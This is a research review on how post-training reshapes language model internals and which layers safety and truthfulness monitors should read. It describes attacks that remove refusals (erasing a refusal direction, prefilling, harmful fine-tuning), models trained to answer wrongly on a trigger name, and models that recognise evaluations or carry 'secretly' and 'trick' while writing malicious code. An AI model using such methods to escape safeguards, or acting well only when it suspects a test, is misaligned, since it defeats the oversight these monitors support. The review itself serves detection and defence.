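*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with post-trained ones, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. Post-training covers all training after pretraining, so the results are not specific to safety.

For factual knowledge, the researchers copied activations from true statements into false ones at every layer and token position, and mapped where this changed whether the model classed the statement as true or false. The maps for Llama's base and Instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because the researchers set the lower half of the scale to zero before comparing the maps. On some datasets, individual positions still differed by as much as half the full scale. Post-training changed the content of the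 representations more than their location. Activations from the base model usually worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had added new representations.

The direction that separates true from false statements also carried over from base Llama to the Instruct model. Probes trained on base Llama classified statements in the Instruct model about as accurately as probes trained on the Instruct model itself, and their accuracy differed by at most 3.8 percentage points.

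Refusal was the exception. The table shows what happened when Du and colleagues took refusal directions from different versions of Llama and either added them to the Instruct model or erased them from it.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after erasing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
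| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, so the Instruct model refuses through a direction that post-training created or greatly altered. But Du and colleagues chose each direction from whichever layer and position worked best, so part of the difference may come from comparing different layers. Their main results don't show in which layers refusal changed. They also counted a reply as a refusal only if it opened with a typical refusal phrase, so even this measurement of internal change depends on the first few tokens.

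Finally, Du and colleagues compared the base and post-trained models' entropy neurons, which are in the last layer and lower confidence without changing the order of the answers. The models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. They conclude that these neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because earlier layers could activate the same neurons more or less strongly after training.

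Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, and their results also suggest that fine-tuned models keep much of the way they represent information internally. With Vicuna's own unembedding, the transferred lens's divergence from Vicuna's final output on general text was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. That difference is small but not negligible, since it would add up to 1.2 bits for a four-byte token.

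A successful transfer shows that the two models use similar coordinates, which is evidence against a wholesale change in representation. It can't show that the middle layers compute the same thing as before. If training moved a vector from the "Sure" direction to the "I cannot" direction at layer 15, the old lens would still decode it correctly.

### From persistence to fragility

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) combines several findings into a general case that safety training is shallow: its effect on the first few tokens, its reliance on a small share of neurons and a single refusal direction, and the tendency of fine-tuned models to revert towards their pretraining. The underlying argument runs roughly as follows:

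1. The base model's computation survives safety training.
2. Training adds only a small change to it.
3. A small change is easy to remove or avoid.
4. Safety is therefore fragile.

There is fairly good evidence that old computations survive for simple facts, toxicity and the abilities of small models. But their survival alone doesn't make a model unsafe. A model has to represent harmful content to recognise it, and the probes of Zhang and colleagues depend on that representation, so a robustly safe model might retain all the same knowledge.

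"Small" means something different in each study. Jain and colleagues found a change in a few neurons, Lee and colleagues a tiny change in nearly all the weights, and Qi and colleagues a change over a few output tokens. None of these implies the others. For example, the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B Chat comes from layer 14 of 32, yet five prefilled tokens often get past the model's refusals, so a mechanism can be in the middle of the network and still act only at the start of a reply.

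The toxicity training changed every layer, but adjusting seven vectors undid it, so the extent of a change doesn't alone determine how easily it can be removed. Adjusting the vectors required access to the weights, whereas prefilling requires only control over the start of the reply. A model may therefore resist one but not the other.

The strongest evidence linking token shallowness to fragility comes from fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. They then repeated the attack with a modified loss that strongly limited changes to its predictions for the first five tokens, which preserved much of the safety training. After full training on the harmful examples, the model gave harmful replies in 4.6% of cases, compared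 with 88.9% under the standard loss.

Greater token depth helped the recovery-trained model withstand prefilling. The model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though in several cases less so than the original. Qi and colleagues note that safety depth may have several dimensions, including the ability to keep safety properties through further training.

### An experiment on both kinds of depth

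To connect the two kinds of depth, researchers would need to vary both the layer and the position in the reply in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues come closest by probing every layer at many points in a reply. However, they didn't compare the trained models with their base versions, and a probe can't show which layers cause a refusal.

A direct test could use three versions of one model: the base, a version with ordinary safety training, and a version with recovery training. All three would receive the same harmful answers, cut off after 0, 5, 20, 100 or 500 tokens. Let d be the logit of a refusal's first token minus the logit of the harmful answer's next token. Researchers would copy the weights of one block of layers at a time from a trained version into the base model and measure

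effect(block, k) = d(base with the trained block, k) − d(base, k)

where k is the number of harmful tokens supplied. They would also make the reverse swap, putting base weights into the trained model, to test which blocks are necessary.

If ordinary safety training is shallow only in tokens, the middle blocks should have a large effect at k = 0 and almost none at k = 20. If it is shallow in layers too, the effect at k = 0 should come mainly from the last blocks.

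The recovery-trained version would be the most informative. If its middle blocks now had an effect at k = 20, training would have extended an existing mechanism to later tokens. If the new effect came only from the last blocks, while a lens showed the harmful continuation still leading in the middle layers, training the model to refuse deeper into its replies would have created a late override.

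## Which layers should a monitor read?

A monitor that checks whether a model's answers are true should usually read a middle layer. A probe trained there tends to keep tracking the truth when the model starts giving false answers, while a probe trained on the last layers may follow the false answers. This can happen even if the late layers don't erase the information about what is true. In the most direct experiment, the last layer still contained almost all of it. For ordinary factual errors, it is less clear that a monitor gains much from reading any layer, because the model's own output scores often contain nearly the same information.

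### Models that give Bob wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make specific errors on questions with known answers. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For example, when a prompt containing "Bob" asked whether a city was the capital of its region, the model had to say yes if the city was the region's largest.

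They then trained linear probes at every layer on Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's answer agree, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two differ in Bob's prompts, so a probe whose outputs stay correct there detects the truth, while one whose outputs become wrong along with the model's answers detects the coming answer.

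In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This simulates the situation of a developer who can check only simple answers but needs to monitor a model on questions nobody can check.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of one trained on Bob's wrong labels in his prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them in the first test and 75% in the harder one, where the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the method's AUROC was 0.79. Its probe used contrast pairs, which are the activations for a question followed by each of the two possible answers.

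### Why late probes follow the answer

Probes trained on Alice's prompts transferred best to Bob's in the middle layers. In later layers, transfer became less predictable, and some probes reproduced the model's wrong answers. Yet when Mallen and colleagues trained a last-layer probe on correct labels in Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of about 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. The late layers therefore still encoded the correct answer in Bob's prompts, even though probes trained on Alice's prompts no longer reliably learned to find it there.

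For example, suppose each vector has one entry for whether a statement is true and another for the verdict the model is about to give, with positive values for "true" and negative values for "false". The probe weights each entry by how much its average differs between true and false statements in Alice's prompts.

| | True statement, Alice | Probe's weights | True statement, Bob | Probe's score for Bob |
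|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 8 |
| Last layer | (2, 6) | (4, 12) | (2, −6) | −64 |

The truth entry is 2 in every case. At the last layer, the verdict entry is larger and was equally reliable in training, so the probe relies mostly on it and classifies Bob's true statement as false. Training the probe on correct labels for Bob's prompts would make it use the truth entry instead, but a developer who had those labels would have little need for a monitor.

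A wrong result from a late-layer probe doesn't show that the model has lost the correct answer, and the same is true of Kumarappan and Mujoo's last-layer probes. Mallen and colleagues' quirky models don't establish a late override either, because the main measurements didn't track whether the correct answer ever ranked first among the output tokens.

### The Earliest Informative Layer rule

A developer can't choose the layer by testing probes on untruthful answers, because those are the cases without reliable labels. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that needs only trusted data. It first finds the informative layers,

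{ layer ℓ : AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5) }

and then picks the earliest one. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out trusted examples, every layer with at least 0.88 counts as informative. If layers 14 to 32 pass, the rule picks layer 14, where the probe already works and the coming answer has had the least opportunity to form.

Mallen and colleagues proposed the rule after seeing where their probes transferred well, so the evidence for it comes from the models they used to find it. These models are also easier to monitor than many real ones, because their errors depend on a single name and, in most of the experiments, fine-tuning trained only small added matrices. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the share recovered in the harder test fell slightly, from 56% to 53% on average over all probing methods. More varied prompts had a larger effect, lowering the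 average for Mistral 7B from 63% to 41%.

A different kind of probe might make the choice of layer less important. Two methods that learned without labels, by looking for directions that give a statement and its negation opposite classifications, rarely switched to following the model's answers, but they were less accurate to begin with. EleutherAI, the research group Mallen belonged to, later used the quirky models to look for a method that generalizes more predictably, and reported no evidence that any method it tried did so.

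### Can a probe know more than the model says?

Developers train a quirky model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. For an ordinary model, we need a separate argument to show that the internal states contain more information than the output.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the most careful definition of such hidden knowledge. For each question, they took a set of correct and incorrect answers and measured

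K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K was calculated with scores from a linear probe, which read the model's internal state after a question and a proposed answer, and separately with scores based on the model's output probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe's K is higher than the K from every output-based score.

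One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability that Gemma 2 9B would produce an answer was higher for the correct one in three pairs. A second score based on the model's output, P(True), is the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(True) was higher for the correct answer in five pairs, and the probe's score was higher in all eight.

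Over about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers each, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

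A misplaced threshold, like that of the model that always answered "YES", can't explain this result, because K only compares answers to the same question. But the probe, unlike P(True), was trained on labelled examples, which might have corrected a tendency in the output scores to favour familiar names, for instance. Gekhman and colleagues kept every person, company and book in the test questions out of the training questions, so the probe could not have memorized the answers.

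Recognizing an answer is also easier than recalling it. The probe read each answer after the researchers had supplied it, so its success doesn't show that the right answer was present in any layer while the model was generating its own reply. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most frequent answer gave 22.0%.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar advantage for numerical estimates in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear models trained on hidden states from a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. Part of this advantage may come from the linear model inferring numbers that the language model never computed. For example, if hidden states encode a region's income and industries,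 a regression can estimate its unemployment rate from them.

### How much depends on the baseline

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took the hidden-knowledge argument furthest. For 50 questions, they subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers from the vector for the right one, and averaged the differences:

δ = mean( h(question, right answer) − mean h(question, wrong answers) )

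They then scored each candidate answer to a new question by how far its vector extended along δ. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 59% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 29% to 80% and Qwen's from 40% to 81%.

The size of these gains depends on the baseline, which scored each answer by how probable its text was after the question. The model didn't see the other options, and an answer can score badly because its wording is unusual.

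A stronger test would label the options with letters and compare the probabilities the model gives each letter. Without this test, the gains show only that the direction beats one way of reading the output. The output might still contain as much information as the hidden states.

Gekhman and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem, because P(True) already has the model judge each proposed answer. But P(True) was by far the best of their output scores and accounted for much of the difference between Llama's small gap and the larger ones, so a better way of questioning the model might narrow the remaining gaps.

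Armstrong and colleagues' results are also weak evidence about which depth is best. The direction worked best at 56% to 70% of depth in all five models, but the search covered only nominal depths of 60% to 90%. The smallest model did best at the shallowest layer tested, so an earlier layer might have worked better. The directions for different tasks were also nearly perpendicular in most models. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to ARC-Challenge improved results on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with about 38 to 45 for one fitted to TruthfulQA. We therefore can't assume that a single "correctness" direction works for every kind of question.

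### What a layer adds to everything else

A monitor normally has access to the model's output as well as its layers, so it matters more how much a layer adds than how well it does alone. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this gain as

gain = AUROC(output information + hidden states) − AUROC(output information)

The researchers tested two models on cybersecurity questions. They took the hidden states from a single layer, fixed in advance at 70% of depth. The output information combined the prompt, the wording and format of the answer, the token scores and the agreement between repeated answers.

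| Task | Gain, Qwen 2.5 7B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the identifier of a known weakness or attack technique | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.029 | 0.060 |

In both models, the hidden states detected errors better in the identifier task than in multiple choice, but they added less to the output information. The identifier task left little room for improvement, since Qwen's identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. When Li and colleagues included the model's full response in the output information for multiple choice, the gain from Llama's hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

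These gains are real, since all four main confidence intervals were above zero, but anyone developing a monitor must decide whether they justify storing and reading activations. The study used only one layer, so it doesn't show whether another would have added more.

### What does a correctness probe detect?

A probe can predict a model's errors by recognizing hard questions. We would then learn little from it about the state of that particular model, and a probe trained on another model's activations should predict the errors just as well.

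Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether probes predict a model's errors better from its own activations than from another model's. They trained the probes to predict from a question alone whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B would answer it correctly. On complete test sets, using the model's own activations gave no advantage for Llama or Qwen. It gave a small advantage for Gemma on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also often the best at predicting the other models' errors.

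The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide a signal found only in a model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On the factual questions in this subset, a model's own activations now had a small advantage in all nine comparisons, with an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative. On the mathematics questions, they had no consistent advantage.

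Testing only on questions where the two models disagree probably exaggerates the practical advantage of reading a model's own activations. Suppose Gemma's activations contain a signal that Gemma will answer correctly. Because the models usually agree, a probe that reads Gemma's activations to predict whether Llama will be correct learns to treat that signal as evidence that Llama will be correct too. On the selected questions, Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so that inference is always wrong. The result is still evidence that models have private signals about their own factual recall, but part of the gap comes from this penalty on the other model's probe.

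Ashuach and colleagues compared probes at every fifth layer and found that the advantage on factual questions first appeared at about 25% to 40% of depth and grew towards the later layers. *No answer needed* reports that the accuracy of question-only probes levels off in intermediate layers and that these probes generalize poorly to mathematics.

An advantage that grows with depth is compatible with the advice to read an early informative layer, because Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of prompts, while Mallen and colleagues tested theirs after the model's behaviour had changed. Late layers can be better for detecting ordinary errors but worse for detecting errors that the training examples didn't include.

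*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the private signal reflects recall rather than truth. If a model knows almost nothing about a person, it may invent a birthplace. If it strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, it may say he was born there, using the same association that lets it correctly answer where he worked. Its internal state should look different from that of a correct answer only when it invents the birthplace from almost no knowledge.

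Researchers separated two kinds of error by blocking attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the output changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. In Llama 3 8B, existing methods detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated ones with only 0.48 to 0.69. Training the model to refuse also worked better on unassociated errors, producing refusals for 82% of them and 33% of associated ones.

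The definition makes some of this similarity inevitable, because it selects wrong answers that depend on the subject at least as strongly as correct ones do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results. They also report two measurements that the definition doesn't directly determine. Disturbing the subject's vector or the last token's vector affected associated errors in much the same way as correct answers.

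Associated errors made up 16% of all wrong answers, but close to 30% of those about the most popular subjects. A monitor tested mainly on obscure people could therefore look reliable but miss many of the errors users encounter.

The distinction also explains why probes suit some targets better than others. Kazei points out that a model's computation determines whether it refuses, so the refusal must be encoded somewhere inside the model. The correctness of an answer also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In Kazei's experiments, hidden states predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than the best prediction from the prompt, a difference within the noise. On obscure facts, they did 2.5 points worse.

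### Unspoken content in the middle layers

A trained probe can find only what its developer thought to label. The J-lens needs no labels, because it returns a list of words for each layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found words in the intermediate layers that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

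In one example, researchers asked the model to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model replied with an ordinary count, but the J-lens also showed words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the final few layers, the next token of the reply replaced these words, so a monitor that read only those layers would have missed them.

Several of the other examples bear directly on safety:

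- When Claude read suspicious search results, the J-lens showed that it had classed them as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to give the model new instructions.
- In tests of alignment, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the intermediate layers even when the reply didn't express them.
- In some of these tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared, a sign that the model had recognized the situation as an evaluation.
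- In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

When Gurnee and colleagues also removed the representations of "fake" and "fictional", the model could show malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. These representations therefore influenced the model's behaviour rather than just reflecting the prompt. This is a reason for a monitor to record signs of evaluation awareness alongside signs of harmful intent, because good behaviour in a test means less if the model has recognized the test.

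These readings need more interpretation than a probe's score. For example, "fake" could refer to an evaluation, a forged document or a character in a story. In its standard form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The examples show that important content can be readable in the intermediate layers, but they don't measure how often a monitor would miss such content or raise false alarms.

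Training can also change these readings. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" then appeared in its intermediate layers in the same situations without the interruption, and its behaviour there improved. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, so in this case the new words reflected a change in how the model worked. A developer should still recheck a monitor after any further training.

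There is also some evidence that when a model thinks about something without writing it, that content fades before the output. Lindsey, at Anthropic, observed this decay in more capable models and suggested that it may occur because they are more confident about the next token. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* examines this suggestion in open models by asking them to think about something while writing out an unrelated sentence and measuring their confidence with the logit lens. If the suggestion is right, a last-layer monitor could become less informative as models get better at prediction, even if the same content remains readable in earlier layers.

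### Using disagreement between layers

A single layer can look normal when the change from one layer to another does not. Mallen and colleagues used this to flag Bob's prompts without any examples of untruthful behaviour. They collected the probe scores from all layers into one list x, calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of such lists on Alice's easy questions, and measured how unusual each new list was:

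distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The covariance shows which layers normally agree. For example, a middle-layer probe and a late-layer probe might each have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on trusted prompts, with a correlation of 0.9 between their scores.

| Middle score | Late score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −2 | 4.5 |

Both prompts have ordinary scores at each layer, but the second is far more unusual because its scores at the two layers don't match. We would expect this pattern if late layers replaced a true verdict with a false one.

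With the better probing methods, the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95. It may have done so partly by recognizing the name "Bob" rather than the wrong answers. The models had hardly learned Bob's errors on the questions about book authors, yet the detector still reached about 0.8 on that set with most probes. It was almost perfect on nearly all the sets where the models did behave differently for Bob and Alice.

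Belrose and colleagues applied a similar idea to the tuned lens. They recorded how a model's predictions changed from layer to layer on normal prompts, then flagged prompts on which the predictions changed in an unusual way. This detected prompt injections with high accuracy. As with the quirky models, the detector needs no examples of the attack. However, a flag doesn't show what is wrong with a prompt, and a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind could also trigger one.

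### Setting up a monitor

One middle layer is probably enough when the developer has trusted labels and wants to detect something the model works out before it answers. The Earliest Informative Layer rule is a sensible way to choose that layer if the trusted examples have the same format as the text the monitor will read. Armstrong and colleagues used a direction fitted to short, fixed answers to choose among five answers that a model had written freely. This did not help. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, went from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice among the same answers would have given 46.7%.

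A late layer is better for predicting what the model is about to do. Kazei's refusal probe, for example, was most accurate at the last layer. But a late probe trained on cases where the model behaves well may fail to detect lies.

Several layers are worth reading when the developer can't predict what the failure will look like, or has examples only of good behaviour. Storing a score from one middle layer and one late layer takes little more space than storing a single score, and the monitor can send the reply to a stronger check when the two disagree. The developer first has to measure how often they disagree on harmless text, because late layers also change the score when they adjust confidence or convert an answer into another language.

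Whatever the layer, the probe should be compared with cheaper methods that use the same labelled examples:

- the model's own output scores, with the decision threshold fitted to those examples
- P(True), or the probabilities of the option letters in multiple choice
- a classifier that reads only the text of the prompt and the reply
- a probe on another model's activations for the same text
- a combination of these, with and without the hidden states

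AUROC alone isn't enough to judge whether the monitor is good enough, because harmful or deceptive replies may be rare. If 100 out of 100,000 replies are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The developer should therefore compare the methods at a false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle.
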